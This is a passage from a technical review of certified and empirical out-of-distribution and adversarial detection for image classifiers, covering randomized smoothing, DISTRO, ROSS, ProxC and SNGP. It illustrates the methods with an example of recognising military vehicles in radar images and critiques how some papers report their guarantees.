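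SPADE's theorem about attacks guarantees that, with a chosen probability, either the classifier abstains or the attacker must have changed the image by at least a minimum amount. This minimum is the typical gap between two classes minus the reach of one class, all divided by the largest factor by which the network can stretch distances. If the gap is 1.0, the reach 0.6 and the factor 20, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.02. The theorem covers altered images from the trained classes, so it complements ProoD. The guarantee for outliers is weaker than it sounds, because SPADE defines an outlier as an image with extreme features. An unfamiliar tank whose features fall among those of the T-72 would not count as one.

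*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) also protects familiar images. It uses a network built to never increase the distance between inputs, and proves that the detector rejects every successful attack within a given L2 radius, but false alarms increase as the radius grows.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies the false alarm rate of a detector that keeps learning while in use. In one test, an attacker moved the features of each outlier three quarters of the way towards the nearest familiar example. False alarms stayed at about 5%, as the certificate required, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

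## Certifying an existing detector with random noise

GOOD and ProoD both depend on interval bounds, so a supplier has to train a special network to get a certificate. Randomized smoothing works with an existing detector of any architecture. It adds separate random noise to each of many copies of the input, runs the detector on them and averages the scores. The average can change only slowly as the input changes, which makes a certificate possible.

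### How averaging limits the score

Let s be a score between 0 and 1, such as the confidence, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The smoothed score is

$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, the noisy copies of the original and of the altered image form two clouds whose centres are r apart. When r is half of σ, the clouds overlap by about 80%, so the detector's average scores over the two clouds can differ by at most 20 percentage points, however irregular the detector is.

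A sharper limit uses the smoothed score p of the unaltered outlier. For the defender, the worst possible detector gives a score of 1 to the noisy copies that lie furthest in the direction of the attacker's move, and 0 to all the others. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For the average to equal p, the score must jump from 0 to 1 at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After a move of r, the share of copies beyond the jump is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). No other detector with the same p can reach a higher average, so

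$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} G(x+\delta) \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the tight guarantee for classifiers that vote on a label. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) state it for any score with known limits. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that averaging scores keeps information that voting loses, since a vote with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%.

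Suppose an image of the eleventh vehicle has a smoothed confidence of 0.2 under noise of σ = 0.12. For a radius of r = 0.06, the upper limit on the smoothed confidence is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.2) + 0.06/0.12) = Φ(−0.842 + 0.5) = Φ(−0.342), or about 36.6%. No change to the image of Euclidean length 0.06 or less can raise the smoothed confidence above this limit. The table gives the limit for other cases with the same noise.

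| Smoothed confidence of the unaltered outlier | Limit at r = 0.06 | Limit at r = 0.12 | Limit at r = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36.6% | 56.3% | 87.7% |
| 40% | 59.7% | 77.2% | 96.0% |
| 60% | 77.4% | 89.5% | 98.8% |

An operator who accepts everything at or above 80% would provably flag all three outliers at a radius of 0.06, but only the first two at 0.12. These radii are small, since changing every value of a CIFAR image by 0.01 moves it a distance of 0.55.

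With ten classes, the confidence never falls below 10%. The version by Chiang and colleagues takes this minimum into account, which improves the limit from 36.6% to 31.2% if the detector averages the highest class probability of each copy.

For a given p, more noise lowers the limit, because the limit depends on r and σ only through the ratio r/σ. But more noise also hides the vehicle, so the smoothed confidence falls for real T-72s too, and may drop below the certified limits of the outliers. Researchers therefore usually train classifiers for smoothing on noisy images, or put a denoiser in front of them.

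The guarantee covers only the smoothed detector, so an operator who tests with smoothing but deploys the original detector has no certificate.

### Sampling error and computing cost

Nobody can calculate the average over all possible noise exactly, so the tester estimates p from a finite number of copies and adds a margin for sampling error. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, list the usual tools: Clopper–Pearson intervals for votes, and Hoeffding or Bernstein bounds for continuous scores. With Hoeffding's bound, n copies and a failure probability α, the margin is

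$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The next table applies it to the outlier above, assuming that the measured average is exactly 20% and that α is 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Upper limit on p | Certificate at r = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.6% | 58.3% |
| 1,000 | 25.9% | 44.2% |
| 10,000 | 21.9% | 39.1% |
| 100,000 | 20.6% | 37.4% |

Franco and colleagues used 10,000 copies per input and a failure probability of 0.001. That probability applies to each certificate separately, so the expected number of invalid limits in a test with 1,000 outliers is at most one. A method that estimates several class probabilities must also divide α among them. Delattre and colleagues found that some earlier work had divided α incorrectly, so the stated failure probability did not hold.

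*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of randomized smoothing. A tester can compute the certificates overnight, but the deployed system also has to average its outputs over noisy copies of every image it receives.

### DISTRO adds a denoiser to ProoD

Franco and colleagues combined smoothing with ProoD, a detector that already had a different kind of certificate. Their system, DISTRO, puts a diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's certified discriminator beside it. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. DISTRO adds noise to the input to mask small adversarial changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove noise in a single step before classification. With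 more steps, the diffusion model could fill in missing detail and so, in effect, determine the class.

The first table shows percentage accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 images. The middle column gives results for a denoiser followed by a classifier trained with outlier exposure, without the discriminator.

| Result | ProoD | Denoiser and classifier | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
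| Accuracy under attack, 2/255 | 2.7 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Accuracy under attack, 8/255 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Certified accuracy, σ = 0.12 | 33.9 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| Certified accuracy, σ = 0.25 | 13.5 | 64.6 | 65.6 |

The denoiser accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and it partly makes up for ProoD's lack of protection for familiar images.

The certified accuracies are less impressive than they look because they count every correctly classified image with a certified radius above zero, however small. Requiring a useful radius lowers such figures considerably. For one smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with noise of 0.25, *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) reports certified accuracies of 74.8% at a radius of zero, 62.9% at 0.2 and 48.1% at 0.4.

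The clean accuracy of 95.5% and the certified accuracy of 82.8% also cannot come from the same classifier under the same noise. If a classifier is right on 95.5% of noisy copies, its majority vote can be wrong on at most 9% of images, so its certified accuracy would be about 91%. The clean figure presumably comes from weaker noise. A buyer should ask for the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy at the noise level used for the certificates.

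The second table gives detection results, averaged over several sets of outliers that include photographs, textures and noise.

| Result (%) | ProoD, CIFAR-10 | DISTRO, CIFAR-10 | ProoD, CIFAR-100 | DISTRO, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 98.7 | 98.7 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Adversarial AUC, L-infinity 0.01 | 64.2 | 83.2 | 43.8 | 62.8 |
| Guaranteed AUC, L-infinity 0.01 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 37.7 | 37.5 |
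| Reported L2 guaranteed AUC | 52.4 | 89.0 | 42.8 | 59.4 |
| Adversarial FPR95 | 86.5 | 34.6 | 97.1 | 58.6 |
| Guaranteed FPR95, L-infinity 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The L-infinity guarantee hardly changes, because it comes from the discriminator, which still receives the original image. DISTRO mainly improves the adversarial AUC, but the size of that gain is uncertain. When Franco and colleagues retrained all the methods with the same architecture and outliers, the advantage over ProoD shrank from 19 points to 7 on CIFAR-10, and from 19 to less than 3 on CIFAR-100. They also acknowledge that random noise makes standard attacks much less effective by disturbing the gradients they follow, so a better attack might fool the detector more often.

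In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) give further reason for doubt. They tested denoisers in front of a large pretrained image model. With little noise, accuracy on clean photographs stayed at about 95%, but one ordinary attack cut accuracy to 46.3% and another to 2.2%. The defence was weaker still when the attack included the denoiser. Strong noise stopped every attack they tried, but lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 94.9% to 80.6%. A radar system would also need a diffusion model trained on radar images.

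### DISTRO's theorem covers the wrong outliers

The reported L2 guaranteed AUC of 89.0% would be by far the best guarantee so far if it meant what the name suggests. It rests on a theorem by Franco and colleagues about the smoothed confidence p, here the largest of the averaged class probabilities. If p is above 1/2, then

$$\max_y G(x+\delta)_y \;\le\; p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \qquad \text{for every } \|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

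The theorem is correct, but it is not very informative about the outliers that matter. The table compares the theorem's bound at σ = 0.12 with the standard limit at the same radius.

| Smoothed confidence p | Radius covered | DISTRO's limit | Standard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | 36.6% at r = 0.06 |
| 55% | 0.015 | 65.0% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 0.030 | 80.2% | 69.4% |
| 66% | 0.049 | 98.9% | 79.5% |
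| 80% | 0.101 | 147.2% | 95.4% |

The theorem gives a useful limit only when the smoothed confidence p that an outlier belongs to a trained class is between 50% and about 66%, and only within a distance of 0.05. Below 50% the theorem does not apply, so an outlier with a smoothed confidence of 20%, which the detector handles well, gets no limit. Above about 66% the limit exceeds 100%, so it does not constrain a probability.

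The theorem also determines the radius, which grows with p. The most confidently misclassified outliers therefore get the largest balls, and an outlier with p = 50.1% gets a ball with a radius near zero. A buyer can't use the theorem to learn what happens within a fixed distance, such as 0.06, of every outlier.

These restrictions are unnecessary because a limit on confidence does not require the top class to stay the same. The formula for the radius comes from a guarantee that the top class does stay the same, and that guarantee requires p to exceed 1/2 when it uses only the top class. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) had already derived the tight guarantee from a limit on how fast a smoothed classifier can change, and the resulting bound holds for every p and every radius. DISTRO's theorem instead assumes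 a constant slope, twice the steepest slope that a smoothed score between 0 and 1 can have.

### What the L2 guaranteed AUC measures

To compute an AUC, Franco and colleagues needed a score for every image, so they gave images without a certificate a score of 0. An outlier with p at or below 1/2 therefore counts as detected whenever the familiar image it is paired with has a certificate, even though an attack could raise the outlier's confidence. For p = 45%, the standard upper limit on that confidence at a radius of 0.06 is 64.6%, compared with the assigned score of 0.

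Familiar images with a certificate received the theorem's upper limit as their score. Attacks on familiar images push the score down, so allowing for them would mean using a lower limit on the score instead.

The theorem's limit also rises with p, so ranking images by the limit gives the same order as ranking them by p. The reported figure is therefore the ordinary AUC of the smoothed confidence on unaltered images, with every confidence of 50% or less set to zero. The example below uses the three familiar inputs and three outliers from the first section, but with smoothed confidences and σ = 0.12.

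| Score used | Familiar inputs | Outliers | Pairs won | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed confidence | 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 8 of 9 | 88.9% |
| DISTRO's L2 score | 2.26, 1.47, 0.65 | 0, 0, 0.80 | 8 of 9 | 88.9% |
| Standard limit on outliers, r = 0.06 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.49, 0.60, 0.77 | 7 of 9 | 77.8% |
| Standard limit on outliers, r = 0.12 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.68, 0.77, 0.89 | 5 of 9 | 55.6% |

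A real guarantee on the AUC falls as the attack radius grows. DISTRO's 89.0% is not tied to a radius, so it is not a lower bound on the AUC for any given attack size.

Franco and colleagues say that their L2 and L-infinity figures cannot be compared directly, because the L2 figure allows any radius above zero while the L-infinity figure fixes it at 0.01, and because the L2 calculation covers both familiar images and outliers. Yet they average both kinds of figure with the other metrics into an overall score, which on CIFAR-10 is 77.1% for DISTRO and 64.1% for ProoD. More than half of DISTRO's 13-point lead comes from the three L2 metrics.

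The L2 figures for other detectors also show a problem. ATOM has an L2 guaranteed AUC of 97.2%, but its certified accuracy is zero because almost any perturbation triggers its extra output for outliers.

The remedy takes little extra computation, because the 10,000 noisy copies already give an estimate of p for each outlier. The standard formula converts that estimate into a certificate at whatever radius the buyer chooses. A supplier who quotes DISTRO's L2 figure should be able to supply these certificates without running the network again.

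### Medians for scores without limits

Averaging works for confidence because confidence has a fixed range. Some detection scores are unbounded, so a few extreme values can dominate the mean. Chiang and colleagues had this problem with object detectors, which output box coordinates, and replaced the mean with the median.

Their certificate follows from the bound for scores between 0 and 1. For any threshold t, the share of noisy copies that score at most t is an average of zeros and ones, so an attacker can change it only slowly. Within a distance r of the image, the median therefore cannot exceed the score at this percentile of the original copies:

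$$\overline{p} = \Phi\Big(\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With r = 0.06 and σ = 0.12, the percentile is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%. When the tester sorts the scores of 10,000 noisy copies, this percentile falls at roughly the 6,915th score, but the tester uses about the 7,060th to keep the failure probability at 0.001. With the same σ, the percentile is 84.1% at r = 0.12 and 97.7% at r = 0.24.

The certificate is tighter when the scores cluster more closely. If they follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, moving the input by half of σ shifts the median by at most 0.5. The shift in the mean has no useful limit in that case, because the score has no maximum. Using the median, a supplier can certify an existing detector, such as one that measures distance in feature space, without first squeezing its score into a fixed range.

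### ROSS measures robustness without proving it

ROSS, by Stoica and colleagues, combines median smoothing with the observation that outliers often have less stable scores than familiar images. It works with an existing detection score, creates 25 noisy copies of the input with σ = 0.1, and computes two numbers from their scores. One is the median, m. The other is the median absolute deviation, or MAD: the typical distance of the 25 scores from m. The final score is

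$$S = \min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0,\, m - S_{95})\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\text{MAD}}\Big)$$

where S₉₅ is the level that 95% of familiar images exceed, and λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. Stability earns a bonus only above S₉₅, because some outliers have scores that are steady but low.

Suppose S₉₅ is 0.70. A T-72 with a median of 0.95 and a MAD of 0.01 scores 0.70 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.20. An unfamiliar tank with the same median but a MAD of 0.10 scores 0.70 + 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 1.08. An empty field with a median of 0.40 stays at 0.40, however stable its scores are.

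Stoica and colleagues tested attacks that lower the scores of familiar images and attacks that raise the scores of outliers. Earlier methods that alter the input often help against only one of these attacks. PRO, for example, searches near each input for a point with lower confidence. Under attacks of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one version of PRO had an AUC of 56.0% when the attack lowered familiar scores, but 10.5% when it raised outlier scores.

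The table gives the AUC in per cent at 8/255, first for the attack on familiar images and then for the attack on outliers. GEN is a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, and fDBD estimates the distance to the boundaries between classes.

| Familiar images | Base score | Without ROSS | With ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 27.9 / 3.8 | 52.3 / 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | 35.5 / 17.9 | 59.1 / 58.8 |
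| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 18.5 / 5.7 | 38.0 / 37.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | GEN | 3.7 / 5.9 | 43.7 / 43.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | fDBD | 11.0 / 11.0 | 42.6 / 44.7 |

The advertised gain of up to 40 points comes from CIFAR-100, where ROSS scores 43.9% and PRO scores 3.9% when both use GEN and the attack raises outlier scores. This is a large improvement, but 43.9% is still worse than random guessing. On CIFAR-10, ROSS with fDBD is only about nine points above chance, with an FPR95 above 80% in both attack directions.

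ROSS also performs worse on unaltered images as the noise increases. These are the results for GEN on CIFAR-10. The last column is the AUC when the attack raises outlier scores.

| Noise σ | AUC without attack | AUC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

The bonus for stability seems to matter less than the median. Without an attack, the median GEN score alone had an AUC of 83.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.7% for ROSS, though ROSS lowered FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the two were almost equal, and instability alone did worse than chance, with AUCs below 40%. With energy, another common base score, the median alone was three points better than ROSS on CIFAR-10. Stoica and colleagues do not report attacks on the median alone, so it is unclear how much the bonus adds to robustness.

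These results are all empirical, and ROSS has no guarantee against untested attacks. The main attacks also targeted the base score instead of the ROSS score. In a small test with five copies, attacks on the ROSS score were weaker, with an AUC about three points higher than under attacks on the base score. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one setting.

A certificate for ROSS may be possible, because the median and the MAD depend only on the share of noisy copies in a given range, and smoothing limits how fast that share can change. But it could not cover the attacks in the table. Changing every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than 17 times the noise level, and at that distance the certificate for the median gives no useful bound.

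ROSS takes much less computation than a certificate. A graphics card can process the 25 copies together, and the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. At the same speed, 10,000 copies in batches of 25 would take about 4.6 seconds per image.

### Smoothed classifiers that can answer "uncertain"

An operator needs to know whether the system will report a vehicle or call the analyst, and a bound on confidence addresses this only indirectly. Däubener and colleagues smooth the decision itself. Their classifier labels each noisy copy "uncertain" if the copy's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and otherwise assigns it a class. The output is the most common label.

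For an image that gets a class label, they certify two distances. Let p_A be the share of votes for the winning class, p_v the share for "uncertain" and p_B the share for the next most frequent class. Within the first radius, the classifier keeps giving the same label. Within the second, it gives either the same label or "uncertain", but never another class:

$$R_1 = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\max(p_B, p_v))\big), \qquad R_2 = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A + p_v) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

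Suppose the votes on a T-72 are 60% for T-72, 30% for "uncertain" and 8% for T-62, with σ = 0.12. An attacker needs a change of at least 0.047 to make the system call the analyst, and at least 0.161 to make it report another vehicle.

On CIFAR-10, the second radius was on average up to 20.9% larger than the radius of the same classifier without an "uncertain" answer. In that case the first radius was 11.8% smaller, so the classifier was harder to mislead but easier to push into answering "uncertain".

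For an outlier, the useful guarantee would be that the answer stays "uncertain". Däubener and colleagues define their radii only for images that get a class label, but the theorem they build on applies to "uncertain" as it does to any other answer. If an image of the eleventh vehicle gets 70% of the votes for "uncertain" and 20% for T-72, the answer stays "uncertain" for every change shorter than 0.06 × (0.524 + 0.842), or 0.082. A supplier could report the distribution of this radius over a set of test outliers, and an operator would learn more from that than from an AUC.

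There is little evidence on real outliers so far. The team used 200 unaltered CIFAR-100 images of telephones and keyboards, and a CIFAR-10 classifier labeled these "uncertain" more often than it did familiar images. They did not certify or attack these images. Most of their certificates used 100,000 noisy copies per input, ten times as many as DISTRO's.

### Cheaper certificates with average-case guarantees

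Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by giving up the guarantee for each image. Their method, ProxC, adds noise to the input once and approves the predicted label if the network's confidence in that label exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a few hundred unlabelled images for which they have also computed the full smoothing certificate. ProxC guarantees that, on average, at most a chosen share α of future inputs will be approved even though an attack has changed their label.

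The threshold has to allow for attacks on the noisy copy. For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, applying the smoothing bound in reverse gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%. ProxC therefore picks a threshold at which at most 2.7% of all unaltered calibration images are approved but lack a full certificate. No attack within the radius can then raise the average rate above 5%.

In an experiment on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing needed 2,000 runs of the network per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. ProxC replaced the 1,950 certification runs with one, for a total of 51.

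| Radius on ImageNet | Certified accuracy, ordinary smoothing | Certified accuracy, ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% |

ProxC can also pass the images it rejects to the full procedure. At a radius of 0.14, this combination needed 829 runs per image on average and approved slightly more images than ordinary smoothing.

The saving applies to familiar vehicles in routine use, but not to the eleventh vehicle. The unaltered inputs must come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the adversary must not control that distribution. The rate can also exceed α for a rare class. Approval means only that a label is probably stable, so ProxC may well approve the wrong label if the classifier consistently mistakes the new vehicle for a T-72.

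## Building an output layer that is less confident far from the training data

A classifier can consistently mistake a new vehicle for a T-72 because it measures how well each known label fits the image, but not how far the image is from its training data. Distance-aware networks measure that distance too. They don't need outliers for training, which would suit a supplier with few radar images of other vehicles, and they process each image only once. Most of them tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but come with no proof that they will be.

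The best-known design is SNGP, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) tested it more widely in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. The Liu who led both papers is not the Liu who worked on the guaranteed detection rate for aliens.

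### What distance awareness means

Both papers call a classifier distance-aware if some summary u of its output, such as the entropy of the class probabilities, rises with the distance between the input and the training data:

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{in}})\big)$$

Here v is an increasing function, and d is the average distance from x to the training examples. The 2020 paper averages the squared distances instead.

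Averaging distances causes a problem when the training data form separate groups. Suppose the data form two equal, tight clusters on a line, at −2 and 2. The empty point at 0 is 2 away from every example, so its average distance is 2. A point at the centre of a cluster is 0 away from half the examples and 4 away from the other half, so its average is also 2. With squared distances, the averages are 4 and 8, so the empty gap counts as closer to the data than the clusters themselves. A new tank could easily fall into such a gap between known types. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) avoids the problem by using the distance to the nearest relevant training data. SNGP defines distance as an average, but the uncertainty it computes also depends mostly on nearby examples.

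### The minimax argument

The argument for distance awareness treats prediction as a game against nature. The classifier assigns probabilities to the possible labels for an input outside the training domain, and nature then picks the true label that gives the prediction the worst score. One possible score is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better.

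Suppose a classifier with ten classes assigns 90% probability to T-72 and 1.1% to each of the other classes. If the true class is one of the other nine, the Brier score is 1.79. A prediction of 10% for every class scores 0.90 whichever class is true. No other prediction has a better worst case, because any uneven prediction gives some class less than 10%, and that class could be the true one. The same holds for the logarithmic loss and a wider family of scores.

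Inside the training domain, we can rely on the classifier's learned probabilities. If π(x) is the probability that x comes from that domain, the best strategy is to weight the learned probabilities by π(x) and the uniform probability 1/K by 1 − π(x). CCU and ProoD both compute this weighted average, but they estimate π(x) differently.

Liu and colleagues conclude that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty estimates, but their theorem shows only that the best prediction depends on π(x). Distance from the training data is one way to estimate π(x), and ProoD's trained discriminator is another.

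The game also assumes that one of the K labels is correct, but none is correct for an eleventh vehicle. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a flat prediction can be too cautious when an outlier resembles a trained class, as a pickup truck resembles a truck. An analyst might well want to know that an unfamiliar vehicle looks most like a T-62, but the system still has to flag it as unfamiliar.

### Feature collapse and the two parts of the network

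A classifier's hidden layers turn an image x into a list of features h(x), and its output layer turns those features into logits. An ordinary output layer multiplies the features by weights, so its confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes. An input that is far from all the training data can also be far from that boundary, and so get a confident prediction.

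Replacing the output layer isn't enough, because the hidden layers may already have discarded the information it needs. A network trained to tell tanks from trucks might learn only to distinguish tracks from wheels. No output layer could then separate a tracked rocket launcher from a tank, because the hidden layers would give both the same features, a problem called feature collapse.

To prevent it, SNGP tries to make the hidden layers bi-Lipschitz, so that distances between features stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

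$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops small input changes from causing large changes in the features.

Liu and colleagues showed that both parts are needed, using a 12-layer network and two-dimensional data with 500 points in each of two crescent-shaped classes. Ensembles of ten networks were uncertain near the boundary between the classes but confident far from the data. When only the output layer was changed, uncertainty still depended strongly on closeness to the boundary. With both parts, uncertainty grew with distance from the crescents, much as it does in an exact Gaussian process, the standard method for such small problems.

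### Spectral normalization and residual blocks

SNGP relies on residual blocks, which many modern networks already contain. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input, so its output is x + g(x). Suppose g is α-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs. The correction can then cancel at most a share α of that distance or add at most the same share. A stack of n blocks therefore satisfies

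$$(1-\alpha)^n\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^n\|x-x'\|$$

To control α, SNGP limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Power iteration estimates this norm by multiplying a trial vector by W and its transpose in turn, rescaling it to length 1 each time, so that the vector turns towards the direction W stretches most. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and a starting vector with equal coordinates, the estimate is 1.94 after one round and 2.00 after two.

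SNGP runs one round of power iteration per training step to compute λ̂, an estimate of the matrix's norm. If λ̂ exceeds a chosen limit c, the training program multiplies the matrix by c/λ̂. Because λ̂ can never exceed the true norm, the rescaled matrix's norm may remain slightly above c.

The next table shows what the formula allows for ten blocks.

| Limit α on each correction | Smallest possible scaling of distances | Largest possible scaling |
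|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 58-fold |
| 0.95 | Practically zero | 795-fold |
| 6 | No lower limit | 282 million-fold |

Even α = 0.5 gives a weak guarantee. If an image of an eleventh vehicle is 10 units from the nearest T-72 image in pixel space, the features of the two images may be anywhere from 0.01 to 577 units apart. At 0.01, the output layer would treat them as the same vehicle.

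The last row of the table uses c = 6, the limit Liu and colleagues chose for image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They chose it because they found that convolutional layers, the main component of such networks, lost accuracy under tighter limits. At that value, the formula no longer rules out feature collapse. The true α also differs from c, because the method controls the norm of a convolution only roughly and other common components also rescale the layers.

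The theorem behind the formula also requires as many features as inputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, but the 2020 version of SNGP reduced its features to 128 numbers before the output layer. Any continuous mapping from 3,072 numbers to 128 must give some different images identical features. Liu and colleagues describe strict preservation of distance as impossible and probably undesirable, and they recommend the smallest c that keeps the original accuracy. A network can still preserve useful distances without meeting the theorem's conditions, but then only experiments can show that it does.

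### The Gaussian process layer

A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point by comparing the point with the training data. SNGP compares features with the formula

$$k(h,h') = \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|h-h'\|^2\big)$$

This similarity is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. Near the training data, the prediction follows the labels and has a small variance. Far away, all the similarities fall to nearly zero, so the predicted logits return to zero and the variance reaches its maximum.

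An exact calculation needs the similarity of every pair of training images, which for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 means a table of 2.5 billion numbers. SNGP instead uses D random cosines, called random Fourier features:

$$\phi_j(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos(w_j\cdot h + b_j), \qquad j = 1,\dots,D$$

The program draws each w_j from a standard Gaussian distribution and each b_j uniformly between 0 and 2π, and then keeps them fixed. When it multiplies each cosine for h by the matching cosine for h′ and adds the products, the random phases b_j average out. The sum is approximately σ² times the mean of cos(w·(h − h′)), and for Gaussian w this mean is exactly the similarity above. Similarity functions of this kind are called kernels, and σ² sets the scale of this one.

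The logit of class k is now φ(h)·β_k, a weighted sum of the cosines. Ordinary training learns the weights β_k together with the hidden layers. For the variance, SNGP uses a Laplace approximation, which treats the uncertainty about the weights as a Gaussian distribution whose width depends on how sharply the training loss curves around the learned values:

$$\Sigma = \Big(I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \text{var}(x) = \phi(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

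The sum runs over the training images, and p_i is the network's highest class probability for image i. The program computes Σ in a single pass through the training data, during the last round of training. With 1,024 cosines, Σ has about a million entries.

For example, let σ² = 1 and suppose that 100 training images share the same cosine features. If the network gives each of them a probability of 90%, each adds 0.09 to the sum. The variance for a new image with similar features is then about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, while an image with completely different features has a variance of 1. But if the network gives each training image a probability of 99.9%, the variance for the similar image is about 0.91. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly may therefore need many more images before the variance is clearly lower for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

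### Why variance alone barely lowers confidence

The last step combines the logits and the variance. The mean-field approximation divides every logit by the same factor before the softmax:

$$p(y\mid x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\text{var}(x)}}\right)$$

Here π is the usual constant, 3.14. In a problem with two classes and a single logit of 4, the confidence without the correction is 98.2%. A variance of 1 divides the logit by 1.18, and the confidence falls only to 96.7%. Lowering the confidence to 80% would take a variance of almost 19.

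Most of the reduction must therefore come from the logit. The next table shows what happens as an input moves away from a single cluster of training data, in an exact Gaussian process with σ² = 1. The last column shows what would happen if the variance changed but the logit stayed at 4.

| Distance in feature space | Logit | Variance | Confidence | Confidence with the logit fixed at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
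| 0 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.67 | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 50.9% | 96.7% |

A larger kernel scale increases the variance, mainly for inputs far from the training data. Liu and colleagues report a "kernel amplitude" of 7.5 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for CIFAR-10. If these numbers are σ², they are also the maximum variances, at which a logit of 4 gives confidences of 88.2% and 79.3%. But the paper also uses the term for σ. In that case, the maximum variance for CIFAR-10 would be 400 and the confidence 57.9%. In the example with 100 similar training images at 90%, raising σ² from 1 to 20 increases the variance for a familiar image only from 0.10 to 0.11.

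The scale can therefore move some outliers across an 80% threshold. Liu and colleagues chose it by minimising the loss on held-out familiar images, without using any outliers. They found that it affected calibration but had little effect on OOD detection. This suggests the AUC is not very sensitive to the scale, but an operator with a fixed threshold should still ask what scale was used and test the threshold on unfamiliar vehicles.

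### What the theorem about distant inputs covers

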